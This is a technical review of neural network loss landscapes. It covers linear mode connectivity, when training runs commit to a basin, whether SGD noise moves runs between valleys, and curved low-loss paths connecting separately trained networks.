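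With SGD noise, a run that starts near the top of the ridge might cross it several times on the way down. Each crossing takes the run into a different basin of attraction, but the loss is still far too high for it to be in a linear basin. The same early phase can therefore involve many basins or none, depending on the definition.

A run can become stable before it reaches its final linear basin. VGG-16 became stable at step 1,000, but in separate interpolation experiments Frankle found barriers between its checkpoints and its final weights until step 8,000. For ResNet-50, the corresponding points were 20% and 44% of training. Between the two points in each run, new noise would no longer have changed the final linear basin, even though a barrier still lay on the straight line to the final weights. A curved route like the one around the tilted ring would produce this gap.

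*Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity* (Singh, Adilova and colleagues, 2024) proposes that real loss landscapes resemble a mountainside with ridges at many heights. Copies of a network that separate near the top can descend on opposite sides of a high ridge, while copies that separate further down have only low ridges between them. The researchers tested this by branching ResNet-20 after 0, 1, 2 and 15 epochs and measuring the training error between the copies throughout the rest of training. Copies made at the start had a wide stretch of high error between them throughout. Copies made after one or two epochs descended together at first, but a lower ridge appeared between them within 10 to 20 epochs and lasted until the end. Copies made after 15 epochs had little more than a slight rise in error between them. The barriers that other researchers measure between finished networks can therefore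 form long before training ends.

Singh and colleagues also derived an approximation for the height of the barrier. Let d be the difference between the weights of two finished copies, and let H₁ and H₂ be their Hessians. If both copies are at minima, the barrier at a point a along the line is approximately

B(a) ≈ ½a(1 − a) dᵀ[aH₁ + (1 − a)H₂]d.

When the two Hessians are similar, the rise in loss between the two networks is largest in the middle, where it equals dᵀHd/8, with d the difference between their weights and H the Hessian. Two distant networks therefore have a barrier between them only if the loss curves upward in the direction that separates them.

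In the ResNet-20 experiments, the formula's predictions were roughly the right size, even though the copies were far enough apart that the neglected terms should have mattered. For two minima on the ring of the first section, the formula gives 4 sin⁴(φ/2), which is four times the true barrier at every angle, so it captures how the barrier grows with distance but not its height. The endpoints are inputs to the formula, so it does not explain why early copies end up separated in steep directions.

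### Convex regions shared by many branches

Comparing two copies tests the loss only along the line between them. Yunis, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *On Convexity and Linear Mode Connectivity in Neural Networks*, trained larger sets of copies from the same checkpoint and examined their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the finished networks. They drew random points from the hull and compared the training loss at each with the loss of the nearest finished network. As a control, they measured the loss at the same distance from that network in a random direction.

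For copies made late enough, almost every point in the hull had a lower loss than the nearest finished network, while the random moves nearly always raised the loss. This held for several classifiers on CIFAR-10 and for a network that reconstructs an audio signal. The hulls were also wide. With 300 copies of a LeNet classifier, the hull extended in as many directions as 300 points allow. Limited computing power kept the ResNet hull to fewer than ten copies. The distances between the finished copies were of the same order as the distance training had covered.

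This is stronger evidence for a shared linear basin than a low barrier between two copies would be. It doesn't prove convexity, because the loss could be low throughout the hull but still uneven. Random averages of many networks also give each network a small weight, so most sampled points lie near the middle of the hull, leaving its edges largely untested.

If training entered a convex bowl at the onset of stability and stayed there, local measurements should show a change at that point. Yunis and colleagues compared the most negative eigenvalue of the Hessian with the largest positive one, and checked whether the loss was convex on the line between two alternative next updates. The negative eigenvalues were small throughout training, and the loss was nearly always convex along those lines. Neither measurement changed noticeably at the onset. They concluded that runs probably commit to a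 region gradually rather than at a single update.

Even within one hull, the finished networks differed noticeably. Where training accuracy was below 100%, the set of examples that every network in a hull got right was far smaller than the set each network got right individually.

### Rapid change in the tangent kernel

A global measure of how the network learns does change when the basin is settled. It is the tangent kernel, which describes how a small training step on one example affects the network's output on another. Let J(x) contain the derivatives of the network's outputs for an input x with respect to every weight. The kernel for two inputs x and x′ is

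κ(x, x′) = J(x)J(x′)ᵀ.

If the kernel κ stayed constant during training, the network would learn like a model that is linear in its weights. Under the usual loss functions, such a model has a convex loss and therefore only one basin. Very wide networks with small learning rates come close to this case. If the kernel changes a lot, the linear approximation and its convex landscape don't describe the run.

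*Deep learning versus kernel learning* (Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) tracked the kernel and the error barriers in the same networks. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier between copies was nearly zero if they separated after the first two or three epochs, or after as many as five in some measurements. This agrees with the earlier branching experiment, where the onset for ResNet-20 at step 2,000 corresponds to about five epochs (one epoch of CIFAR-10 is about 390 steps at a batch size of 128).

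Fort and colleagues measured how fast the kernel changed by comparing kernels 0.4 epochs apart, ignoring differences in overall scale. The kernel changed rapidly while the barrier was large, then at a slower, steady speed once the barrier had vanished. The same pattern appeared in a run with a constant learning rate, so the scheduled drops in learning rate did not cause the slowdown.

They then trained networks normally for a while, switched to linear approximations of them, and trained those. Switching after three or four epochs reduced the error by at least a factor of three compared with switching at the start. But to match a normal run of 200 epochs, they had to switch at epoch 30 to 90. Networks therefore learn a good deal after the basin is settled. The final predictions of the copies also became more similar the later the copies separated, even after the barriers had disappeared.

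The kernel changed rapidly while the barrier fell, but this doesn't establish that one caused the other. Both could result from the large changes in the weights early in training.

### Perturbing the weights without noise

In the 2020 experiments, the copies received different noise at every step after they separated, so it is unclear whether the network was sensitive at step k or whether thousands of different updates gradually pulled the copies apart. Kwok and colleagues trained a network to a chosen step, copied it, and slightly changed the weights of one copy. Both copies then received the same mini-batches in the same order with the same augmentation, on hardware set to compute deterministically. Without the change to the weights, the two copies finished identical, so any difference between them must have come from that change.

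Kwok and colleagues perturbed the copies in two ways. The first followed the gradient of a random mini-batch, as if one copy had taken an extra training step of a chosen length. The second moved the weights in random directions, scaled to match the starting weights in each layer. A perturbation of size 1 was as large as the network's starting weights.

At the start of training on CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 was so sensitive that gradient perturbations of size 0.0001, or 0.01% of the starting weights, led to large barriers in training loss between runs. Changing a single weight by a similarly small amount, well below the variation from non-deterministic hardware, was also enough. Two runs with identical settings and data order can therefore end in different linear basins just because the processor adds numbers in a different order.

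The sensitivity fell quickly. The same perturbations caused much smaller barriers when Kwok and colleagues applied them at step 125 of 25,000, well before the warm-up ended at step 500. Halfway through training, only perturbations about 10% of the size of the starting weights still produced a barrier. Stability thus continues to increase long after a network can withstand ordinary SGD noise.

These times do not contradict the onset at step 2,000 in the earlier experiment, because a single small perturbation is a milder test than different noise for the rest of the run. To check this, Kwok and colleagues scaled their perturbations to the size of SGD noise, and the resulting barriers were no higher than those from continuous noise.

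Early in training, the direction of the perturbation made little difference, since random and gradient perturbations both led to high barriers. Later, networks withstood random perturbations better than gradient ones. A measurement of stability late in training therefore applies only to the kind of perturbation tested.

Kwok and colleagues called this sensitivity the butterfly effect, a popular image of chaos. In a chaotic system, small differences typically grow exponentially at first. Neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, so the term describes the outcome better than it describes how the copies diverged.

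Kwok and colleagues tested whether the copies had ended in the same basin apart from the order of their units. They used an algorithm that reorders one copy's units to bring its weights as close as possible to the other's. This did not reduce the barriers at all. A better algorithm might find an ordering that does, but this one partly reduces barriers between networks with unrelated starting weights, so its failure here suggests that unit order was not the main difference between the copies. The copies' internal representations also differed more when the barrier was higher. The early perturbations therefore seem to have changed what the networks computed, not just the order of their units.

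### Learning rate, width and data

How early a run commits also depends on the training schedule and the architecture. Kwok and colleagues made ResNet-20 more stable by lengthening the warm-up from 2% to 20% of training. Of the single changes they tested, switching to ResNet-8, a shallower and wider network with a similar number of weights, improved stability the most, but this comparison cannot separate the effects of depth and width. Combining ResNet-8 with the longer warm-up helped further but did not eliminate the barriers caused by perturbations at the start of training.

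Altıntaş, Bachmann and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Linear Mode Connectivity*, had isolated more of these factors in small networks. They trained pairs of networks from the same starting weights with different noise. On MNIST, fully connected networks with one hidden layer had almost no barrier between them when trained with SGD. With Adam at a high learning rate, the barrier in training error was 2.92 percentage points, and a warm-up over the first 5% of training reduced it to 0.17. The effect of such a brief change at the start is consistent with runs becoming committed to a basin early in training.

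Depth can create barriers even when the network computes a linear function. A network of several linear layers multiplies their weights together, so its loss isn't convex in the weights. The table shows the barriers in training error that Altıntaş and colleagues found for such networks on mini-batches of 1,024 images.

| Linear layers | SGD, rate 0.01 | Adam, rate 0.001 | Adam, rate 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|
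| 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 1.45 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 48.91 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 74.32 | 68.87 |

The barrier therefore depends on the optimiser settings and the dataset as well as the architecture. With four layers, it was either negligible or almost 50 points, depending on the learning rate of one optimiser. Adding nonlinear units to deeper networks produced barriers under SGD as well. Convolution, which reuses the same weights at every position in an image, also produced barriers, while a version with separate weights at each position stayed connected. Barriers were larger, relative to accuracy, on harder datasets. These results help explain why LeNet on MNIST was the exception in 2020, since it combined a small network with an easy task.

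The evidence on batch size is less clear. Altıntaş and colleagues found that it had no significant effect in their preliminary tests. Kwok and colleagues link larger batches to greater stability and weight decay to lower stability in their main text, but report the opposite for both in their appendix.

In *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025) found that larger batches did lower the barriers between copies trained on different data, as did smaller learning rates, in many cases to near zero. They gave two copies with the same starting weights separate halves of a dataset, and kept the order of the labels and the other randomness the same for both. With mini-batches of 32 images, copies of the deeper networks generally ended with barriers or large drops in accuracy between them, while copies of networks with one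 hidden layer did not.

Their explanation treats the difference in data as another source of gradient noise. They use an established estimate of the scale of SGD noise,

g = η(N/B − 1),

where η is the learning rate, N the number of training examples and B the batch size. For half of CIFAR-10, or 25,000 images, and a learning rate of 0.001, g is about 0.78 for batches of 32 and 0.023 for batches of 1,024. Noise on this smaller scale pushes the copies apart less during the period when their destination is open. ResNets remained unstable, however, when one half of the data contained 80% of the examples of some classes and the other half only 20%, even under training conditions that had kept them connected on balanced halves.

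Hepburn and colleagues measured most of their barriers on test data, which can hide a change of basin. Three-layer networks on CIFAR-10 had no barrier in test loss, but accuracy between them was about 16% lower than at the networks themselves. In a related case with different starting weights, the training loss had a clear barrier where the test loss was flat, apparently because averaging the networks offset some of their overfitting. Copies trained on different halves of the data also descend different loss surfaces, so whether they share a basin depends on which surface the experimenters use to compare them.

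### Fine-tuning from a shared checkpoint

Fine-tuning, the further training of a pretrained network on a new task, resembles branching a run late in training, because all the copies start from weights with a long shared history. One might therefore expect the copies to be stable from the first step of fine-tuning, and more stable after longer pretraining.

Kwok and colleagues largely found this for small image classifiers in 2025. They pretrained ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10, and also did the reverse. When fine-tuning started from late checkpoints, perturbations of up to 1% of the size of the starting weights led to barriers of 0.01 or less. When it started from a checkpoint only 0.24% of the way through pretraining, the network was almost as sensitive to perturbation as one trained from scratch.

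The copies did not stay close together, though. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 from a late checkpoint, a perturbation of size 0.00001 left the copies about 39 units apart in weight space, and one a thousand times larger left them about 40 units apart. The loss barrier between them was zero to two decimal places in both cases, so they had evidently separated along directions in which the loss was nearly flat. This is consistent with the formula from Singh and colleagues.

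Longer pretraining did not always increase stability. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned checkpoints of MultiBERT, a language model, taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of five language tasks, the last checkpoint produced the largest barriers. One of these was QNLI, in which the model must decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Despite these larger barriers, the last checkpoint reached the highest accuracy on QNLI after fine-tuning, at 91%, compared with 84% for the earliest.

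OLMo-1B, a language model with about a billion weights, showed the same tendency when fine-tuned on school mathematics problems. Checkpoints from later in its 3 trillion tokens of pretraining led to higher barriers. A vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, had barriers about ten times as high with an extra round of training on ImageNet as a model of the same size without it. In all of these models, earlier and larger perturbations during fine-tuning caused higher barriers, as they did when networks were trained from scratch.

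Kwok and colleagues suggest that long pretraining may fit a model so closely to its original data that small changes disrupt it. They did not test this explanation, and they averaged only two runs for each fine-tuning setting. A simpler reason not to expect stability to carry over to fine-tuning is that a new task defines a new loss surface. A network that has committed to a basin of the pretraining loss may still start fine-tuning near a ridge of the new surface.

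## Whether noise moves a run between valleys

Many physicists who study neural networks think SGD noise moves weights between valleys in the same way that random kicks from heat occasionally carry a molecule over an energy barrier into another minimum. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) reviews this picture. The noise gets stronger as the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size increases.

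### How long an escape takes

In the simplest thermal model, the noise is equally strong everywhere and in every direction. The average wait before a run escapes a valley is then proportional to exp(ΔL/D), where ΔL is the height of the barrier above the minimum and D is the noise strength. This factor is about 7 when the barrier is twice the noise strength and about 22,000 when it is ten times the noise strength, so the wait is roughly 3,000 times as long in the second case. A modest change in noise can therefore determine whether a run moves freely between valleys or never leaves the one it is in.

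SGD noise differs from heat because it comes from disagreement between training examples about which way to move. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, worked out its strength near a minimum when the loss is the mean squared error. The gradient for one example is its error multiplied by the gradient of the network's output. When the errors are small, so are the gradients, and different mini-batches hardly disagree. The covariance of the noise is approximately

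Σ ≈ (2L/B)H,

where L is the current loss, B the batch size and H the Hessian at the minimum. The noise is therefore strongest in steep directions, almost absent in flat ones, and fades as the loss falls. In two image classifiers, Mori and colleagues found that its overall strength was roughly proportional to the loss late in training, though not early.

They then measured time with a clock that runs faster when the loss is high. On this clock, the run behaves as if it had noise of constant strength and were descending the logarithm of the loss. The thermal law applied to a logarithm gives a power law. When the noise is weak, the escape rate is

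κ ≈ (√(h|hₛ|)/2π) × (Lₛ/L₀)^−(B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2).

Here L₀ and Lₛ are the losses at the minimum and at the saddle on the escape path, h and hₛ are the curvatures along that path at those two points, η is the learning rate, and n is the number of steep directions at the minimum.

The wait now depends on the ratio of the two losses, not their difference. Suppose B/(ηh) is 5 and n is 4, so the exponent is −4. For a minimum at a loss of 0.1 and a saddle at 0.2, the ratio multiplies the wait by 2⁴ = 16. For a minimum at 0.01 and a saddle at 0.11, it multiplies the wait by 11⁴, or about 14,600. The barrier is 0.1 high in both cases, but the second escape takes about 900 times as long. The formula predicts no escape from a minimum with zero loss, because every example is fitted and there is no noise left. Networks with enough weights to fit all their training data approach this state, so any hopping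 has to happen mostly before they reach it.

The formula of Mori and colleagues is a power law in the ratio of the losses. The learning rate appears in the exponent, so weaker noise still lengthens the wait exponentially. Huang and Deng describe this result as a power law in the learning rate, which doesn't match the formula.

Mori and colleagues tested the formula on a network with 10 hidden units that sorted MNIST digits into odd and even. They trained it until the loss levelled off at about 0.035, changed the learning rate and batch size, and recorded how long the loss took to exceed various thresholds. Over 100 runs, the average time followed the predicted power law when they set n to 9, close to their rough estimate of 10 from the Hessian. They used thresholds because it is hard to tell when a real network crosses a barrier, so they did not observe any escapes. Their formula fitted linear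 regression just as well, where the loss has a single minimum and no barriers. The experiment therefore supports the theory's account of how noise moves a run up the walls of a valley, but doesn't show that there was another valley on the other side.

The theory also doesn't guarantee that noise will free a trapped run. *SGD with a Constant Large Learning Rate Can Converge to Local Maxima* (2021) constructs landscapes in which escape is arbitrarily slow whatever the training settings. In its simulations, an intermediate learning rate was best for escape.

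Some researchers have proposed that the weights can leave a valley faster if gradient noise sometimes contains very large kicks. A single kick can then carry them out, and the time this takes depends mainly on the valley's width rather than its depth. Huang and Deng report that this remains disputed. The large kicks may result from noise that varies with the weights or, in language models, from the very uneven frequencies of words.

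### Branching without noise

The most direct evidence for hopping comes from Yang and colleagues' 2026 experiments on the MNIST classifier described in the first section. To find which valley an SGD run occupied at various points, they copied the network at each point and finished training the copy without mini-batch noise.

Yang and colleagues measured the similarity of two finished copies by dividing the number of test images that both got wrong by the number that at least one got wrong. If two networks each make 200 errors and share 150 of them, the similarity is 150/250 = 0.6. Reordering hidden units doesn't affect this measure. They defined the freezing time as the earliest point after which all new copies end up with a similarity above a fixed threshold. Copies made earlier could end up quite different.

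Copies made later also reached better solutions. Over 20 runs, the test loss at the endpoints fell and their flatness rose as the branching point approached the freezing time, and both changed more slowly for branching points after it. Yang and colleagues measured flatness as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. Shifting weights between layers can change this number without changing the network's output, but they argue that this happens in all the copies alike and so can't explain why later ones are flatter.

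They then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs from the same starting weights at each setting. Stronger noise delayed freezing, as measured by the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate, since larger steps move the weights farther. By this measure, a run that freezes at step 1,000 with a learning rate of 0.05 freezes later than one that freezes at step 5,000 with a rate of 0.005. Stronger noise also produced flatter and more widely scattered endpoints. Test accuracy varied little, though the best of the 20 runs tended to do better when the noise was stronger. In most settings, runs froze by the time they first classified every training image correctly, which fits the expectation that hopping should stop once the loss is very low.

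To explain these results, Yang and colleagues built a landscape with two weights in which one valley splits into two:

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x − g₁(y))/f₁(y) for x ≥ 0,

L(x, y) = L₀(y) + x(x + g₂(y))/f₂(y) for x < 0.

Training moves the run towards larger y, along which L₀ falls. At y = 0, both g₁ and g₂ are zero and there is a single valley at x = 0. As y grows, the minima move apart to g₁/2 and −g₂/2, and a ridge forms between them. The functions f₁ and f₂ set how flat the two valleys are. Both valleys flatten during training, but f₁ is always larger, so the valley on the right is always the flatter one. The barrier has the same height from either side,

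ΔL = C y²/(y + y_f)²,

where C is its final height and y_f controls how quickly it grows.

The noise in this model follows the curvature, so it is weaker in the flatter valley. The main factor in the time a run takes to leave a valley is exp(ΔL·f/2ησ), where f is the valley's flatness and σ falls as the batch size rises. Suppose the right-hand valley is four times as flat as the left-hand one, and the exponent is 2 on the left and 8 on the right. Leaving the right-hand valley then takes about e⁶, or 400, times as long, ignoring factors that change more slowly. A run that keeps moving between the valleys therefore spends most of its time in the flatter one.

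Stronger noise weakens this preference at any given stage of training. Doubling the noise in the example reduces the exponents to 1 and 4, and the ratio of the waits to about 20. Yet the real networks reached flatter solutions when the noise was stronger. In the model, stronger noise also keeps the run moving between valleys until a later stage, when the preference for the flatter valley is greater. This second effect outweighed the first in simulations, so more runs ended in the flatter valley as the learning rate or the noise strength rose. Each setting was simulated 2,000 times, with half the runs starting on each side.

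### What a change of endpoint establishes

If noiseless training from two points of a run leads to different minima, the run has changed its basin of attraction, but it may not have climbed a barrier. In the two-valley model, when y is a tenth of y_f, the ridge between the valleys has reached only (1/11)² of its final height, or less than 1%. A run that changes sides at that stage crosses nearly level ground while its overall loss keeps falling.

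The escape-rate formula doesn't apply to this early drifting, when hops are frequent, because it assumes that the barrier is much higher than the noise. Yang and colleagues state this assumption in their derivation. The assumption holds once escapes have become rare, so the formula can describe how hopping stops.

The interpolation test that Xing and colleagues applied to individual updates could also miss changes of side early in training. The landscape from the last section, (x² − 1)² + y², has minima at x = 1 and x = −1. At (0.02, 1.5), the loss is about 3.25. A step at a learning rate of 0.05 lowers y to 1.35, and a small amount of noise can move x to −0.02, where the loss is about 2.82. Noiseless descent from there would end at x = −1 instead of x = 1, but interpolation along the step finds no barrier because the loss falls the whole way.

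The timing also suggests that the two studies measured different events. Xing and colleagues found no barriers in the first epoch and only a few small ones later. In the 2026 experiments, the endpoint changed early in training and then stopped changing. Yang and colleagues compared the endpoints at step 2,000, which is less than two epochs if the network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images. The later small barriers are therefore unlikely to correspond to the endpoint changes that stopped at the freezing time.

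A run can therefore change basins of attraction early on without crossing a barrier. If basins are instead defined as connected regions below a given loss, the same run may stay in one basin throughout. At the loss of 2.82 in the example, the two sides are in one region because the saddle between them has a loss of only 1. The definition of linear basins doesn't apply yet because the loss is still too high.

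The two accounts do conflict if hopping means that a run settles near the floor of a valley, waits there and then climbs out. Escape-rate theory describes this sequence, and Yang and colleagues' summary, in which runs repeatedly escape from sharp valleys, suggests it too. Such climbs should often show up as barriers under early updates, and the waits should have produced plateaus in the displacement curves of the glass experiments. Neither appeared in over-parametrised networks. The evidence favours the view that runs drift between basins of attraction on the way down rather than repeatedly climbing out of low-loss valleys.

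Even the claim that the endpoints lie in separate valleys needs more support. As a run drifts along the ring of minima from the first section, the endpoint it would reach without further noise changes continuously, but the run stays in the same valley. In a real network, this drift could change which images the network gets wrong. Yunis and colleagues had already found networks that shared a low-loss convex hull but made different errors.

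A drift could also account for the rising flatness. Huang and Deng describe how training with finite steps behaves like descent on a slightly altered loss. For full-batch gradient descent, the altered loss is approximately

L + (η/4)‖∇L‖²,

and mini-batches add similar terms that grow with the ratio of the learning rate to the batch size. These terms penalise large gradients and can push a run gradually towards flatter regions. When the labels receive fresh random noise during training, some models even drift slowly along a connected set of zero-error solutions. Stronger noise could therefore lead to flatter endpoints without any hops between valleys.

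Measuring the loss between the finished copies of one run would help decide between these explanations. Yang and colleagues report barriers between the endpoints of separate SGD runs, but their main text doesn't include this measurement for copies branched from a single run. A low-loss straight line between an early copy and a late one would suggest that the run drifted along one valley. A barrier would rule out a shared linear basin, though a curved valley could still connect the two copies.

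### Steps that overshoot the walls

A large learning rate can push a run out of a sharp valley even without noise. Each step multiplies the distance from the valley floor by 1 − ηh, as the second section showed, so the swings grow if the curvature h is more than 2/η, which is 40 at a learning rate of 0.05. A run leaves a minimum sharper than this however high the barriers around it are, without a long wait for a rare series of noisy steps to carry it out.

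Growing swings need not carry the run into another valley, because they can also push it along the floor to a flatter part of the same one. The loss

L(u, v) = ½u²v²

shows how. The loss is zero wherever v = 0, so this line is the floor of a valley, and the curvature across it is u². Start at u = 3 and v = 0.1 with a learning rate of 0.25. The curvature of 9 exceeds the limit of 8, so v changes sign at each step and grows. The loss rises from 0.045 to about 0.34 after seven steps. Meanwhile the larger values of v push u down, and once u² is below 8 the swings die out. The run settles near u = 2.59, where the curvature is about 6.7.

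This kind of episode, in which the loss shoots up and the run then lands somewhere flatter, is called a catapult. In this example the run has moved a short way along one connected floor, and the loss is zero everywhere on the straight line between the sharp minimum at u = 3 and the run's final position. Someone who saw only the loss curve might mistake the spike for a climb over a barrier. On other landscapes, a large step does land on the far side of a hill, as the step from −1.5 to 1.5 in the second section did.

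Networks often train close to this limit. Huang and Deng explain that under full-batch gradient descent, the largest Hessian eigenvalue tends to rise until it reaches about 2/η and then stays near it, a regime called the edge of stability. The swings stop growing because cubic terms in the loss push the run back towards lower curvature, much as the growing v pushed u down in the example. Mini-batch noise usually keeps the curvature even lower.

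Instability is therefore another possible reason why SGD ends in flat regions. Yang and colleagues distinguish their mechanism from it, since all the valleys in their model are stable and the run still tends to end up in the flatter one. Instability therefore isn't necessary for this tendency, but it could still have contributed in the real networks, some of which trained at a learning rate 50 times higher than others.

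### Restarting the learning rate

SGD with warm restarts lowers the learning rate along a cosine curve almost to zero, then abruptly resets it to its maximum and repeats. One common explanation for the method's success was that the run settles into a minimum as the rate falls, and the restart then pushes it out towards another.

In *Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis*, Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) tested this explanation on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10. The learning rate fell from 0.05 to 0.000001 in cycles that doubled in length, with restarts after epochs 10, 30 and 70. They saved the weights at epochs 30, 70 and 150, each at the end of a cycle, and measured the training loss along the straight lines between them. The lines from epoch 30 to 150 and from epoch 70 to 150 both had clear barriers. In an ordinary run, where the learning rate only stepped down, they found no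 barrier on any of the three lines between checkpoints from before and after the drops.

The ordinary run agrees with Frankle's 2020 measurements, in which VGG-16's barriers disappeared well before epoch 55, the earliest of these checkpoints. With restarts, a barrier could still separate the epoch-70 checkpoint from the final weights. By the usual working definition, the restarted run changed linear basins long after an ordinary run would have stopped.

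Gotmare and colleagues rejected the claim that the run had settled in several local minima and escaped from each. They found a low-loss path with a single bend between the weights at epochs 70 and 150, and mapped the loss on the plane through the two checkpoints and the bend. Neither checkpoint was strictly a local minimum, and the two did not appear to lie in different basins. They called this popular explanation a possible oversimplification, but concluded that restarts carry a run over barriers.

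The measurements don't fully support even that conclusion. A barrier counted as crossed if the loss on the straight line between two checkpoints rose above the loss at both ends. As in the tilted ring, a run that follows a curved valley meets this criterion even if its loss never rises. The restarted run might have gone around the hill, or passed above it while the learning rate was high. The barrier also depended on whether the loss was for training or validation data. Between epochs 70 and 150, the part of the plane with higher training loss had lower validation loss than either checkpoint.

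The two-valley model of 2026 suggests that a restart could start a run hopping between valleys again if it comes soon enough. A falling learning rate freezes the run early, while the barrier between the valleys is still fairly low, so the stronger noise after an early restart can carry the run across. Later, the barrier may be too high even for the maximum learning rate. Running noiseless descent from points just before and just after each restart would test this prediction.

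### SGD against an optimiser without noise

If noise keeps runs out of sharp, isolated valleys, an optimiser without it should end in them more often. In *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape*, Yu and Morozov (2026) compared SGD with a version of L-BFGS, which uses estimated curvature to choose each step's direction. Their version used the whole dataset at every step and searched along that direction for the best step length. They trained four small networks on MNIST, each with tens of thousands of weights. For each network and optimiser, they started 75 runs from different random weights and kept the 48 with the lowest training loss.

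They then looked for low-loss paths between 300 random pairs of solutions in each set. Each path was a straight line plus ten sine waves, which they adjusted to reduce the loss along the path, with a small penalty for length. For three of the four networks, the highest loss on the path was lower between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions. The exception was an autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input, in which L-BFGS hardly overfitted.

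Yu and Morozov call this highest loss the barrier height, but unlike the loss barrier used elsewhere, it doesn't subtract the loss at the ends. This makes their result stronger for fully trained networks, because the SGD solutions had the higher training loss, so a lower peak between them means a much smaller rise. However, the measured height is only an upper limit on the height of the lowest pass, and ten waves may not be flexible enough to find the best route between the L-BFGS solutions, which were further apart.

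The comparison also changes more than the noise, since L-BFGS chooses both the direction and the length of its steps differently. Full-batch gradient descent from the same starting weights would have been a better control. Because every run had its own random start, the results show only where the two optimisers finish. An SGD run could end in a well-connected region because it moved there from a sharper valley, or because its early steps never took it into a sharper valley.

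## Curved low-loss paths between separately trained networks

Networks trained from different random weights usually have a high loss barrier on the straight line between them. In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths that avoid it.

### Training a path with one bend

Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, held two trained networks fixed and trained the path between them. In the simplest version, the path consists of two straight segments that meet at a bend θ, which is itself a full set of weights. If the two networks have weights w₁ and w₂, the point at position t on the path is

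φ(t) = 2[tθ + (½ − t)w₁] for t ≤ ½,

φ(t) = 2[(t − ½)w₂ + (1 − t)θ] for t > ½.

Ideally, one would minimise the average loss per unit of length. The gradient of that average is hard to estimate, because moving the bend also changes the length of the segments. Garipov and colleagues therefore minimised the average over t,

ℓ(θ) = ∫₀¹ L(φ(t)) dt,

which was nearly the same in all their experiments.

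The bend starts halfway between the two networks. Each update draws t at random from between 0 and 1, computes the weights at φ(t), and finds the gradient of the loss there on a mini-batch. By the chain rule, the gradient for the bend is this gradient times 2t on the first segment or 2(1 − t) on the second. The update then moves the bend against its gradient. Points near the middle of the path therefore affect the bend most, and points near the ends hardly affect it. The researchers trained smooth Bézier curves, φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂, in the same way.

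A path with a low average loss could still have a narrow spike, so they measured the loss at 121 points on each path. The table gives the highest training loss they found, including the penalty on large weights.

| Network and dataset | At the ends | Straight line | Bézier curve | One bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.569 | 0.040 | 0.045 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.613 | 0.022 | 0.047 |
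| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.203 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.941 | 0.141 | 0.200 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.530 | 0.098 | 0.109 |

The curved paths were between 1.3 and 3.5 times as long as the straight lines. More than one curved path could join the same two networks. For one pair of VGG-16 networks 50 units apart, two searches produced bends 29.6 units apart. Test error varied more along the paths than training loss did. On the bent path between the Wide ResNets, it reached 10.4%, compared with 4.6% at the ends, although every network on that path classified the training images perfectly.

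Some low-error paths are trivial. In a ReLU network without batch normalisation (a rescaling of each layer's outputs), one can shrink all the weights towards zero without ever changing the predicted class, then grow the second network's weights from zero. The training loss rises a great deal along such a path. Garipov and colleagues showed that their curves were not trivial by combining the predictions of one endpoint with those of other points on the curve. For ResNet-164, combining the endpoint with a point 40% of the way along improved the predictions as much as combining it with the other endpoint, so the networks on the path computed usefully different functions.

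### Relaxing a chain of points

Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues (2018), in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, looked for the path between two trained networks whose highest loss is as low as possible. Chemists call this a minimum-energy path, and its highest point is a saddle of the loss. The search starts with a few points spaced along the straight line between the networks. Each point moves downhill only at right angles to the path, because otherwise the points would slide away from the saddle and the search could not measure the loss there. The algorithm then spaces the points evenly again and repeats. It inserts another point wherever the loss between two neighbours rises well above the value expected from their own losses.

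This procedure, called AutoNEB, can get stuck on a path whose peak loss is higher than necessary. Draxler and colleagues reduced this problem by working with ten networks at a time. Curved connection, unlike linear connection, is transitive. If one path joins network A to B and another joins B to C, together they join A to C, and the highest loss on the combined path is the higher of the two peaks. A bad path can therefore be replaced by a detour through other networks.

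The table compares the average training loss of the networks with the average highest loss on the paths that remained after these replacements.

| Network | CIFAR-10: ends | CIFAR-10: path | CIFAR-100: ends | CIFAR-100: path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 convolutional layer, 12 channels | 0.543 | 0.638 | 1.617 | 1.903 |
| 1 convolutional layer, 96 channels | 0.332 | 0.390 | 1.055 | 1.330 |
| 3 convolutional layers, 48 channels | 0.092 | 0.116 | 0.439 | 0.612 |
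| ResNet-20 | 0.016 | 0.032 | 0.353 | 0.544 |
| ResNet-56 | 0.002 | 0.014 | 0.043 | 0.298 |
| DenseNet-100 | 0.0005 | 0.0026 | 0.005 | 0.022 |

Draxler and colleagues concluded that the passes, the points of highest loss on the paths, get lower as networks get wider and deeper, until they essentially vanish. Part of this trend comes from the lower loss of the trained networks at the ends of the paths. Going from 12 to 96 channels reduced the height of the passes above the ends from 0.095 to 0.058 on CIFAR-10, but only from 0.286 to 0.276 on CIFAR-100. Between ResNet-20 and ResNet-56, the height on CIFAR-100 grew from 0.191 to 0.255. ResNet-56's training loss first fell below the level of its passes at epoch 71 of 136, about halfway through training.

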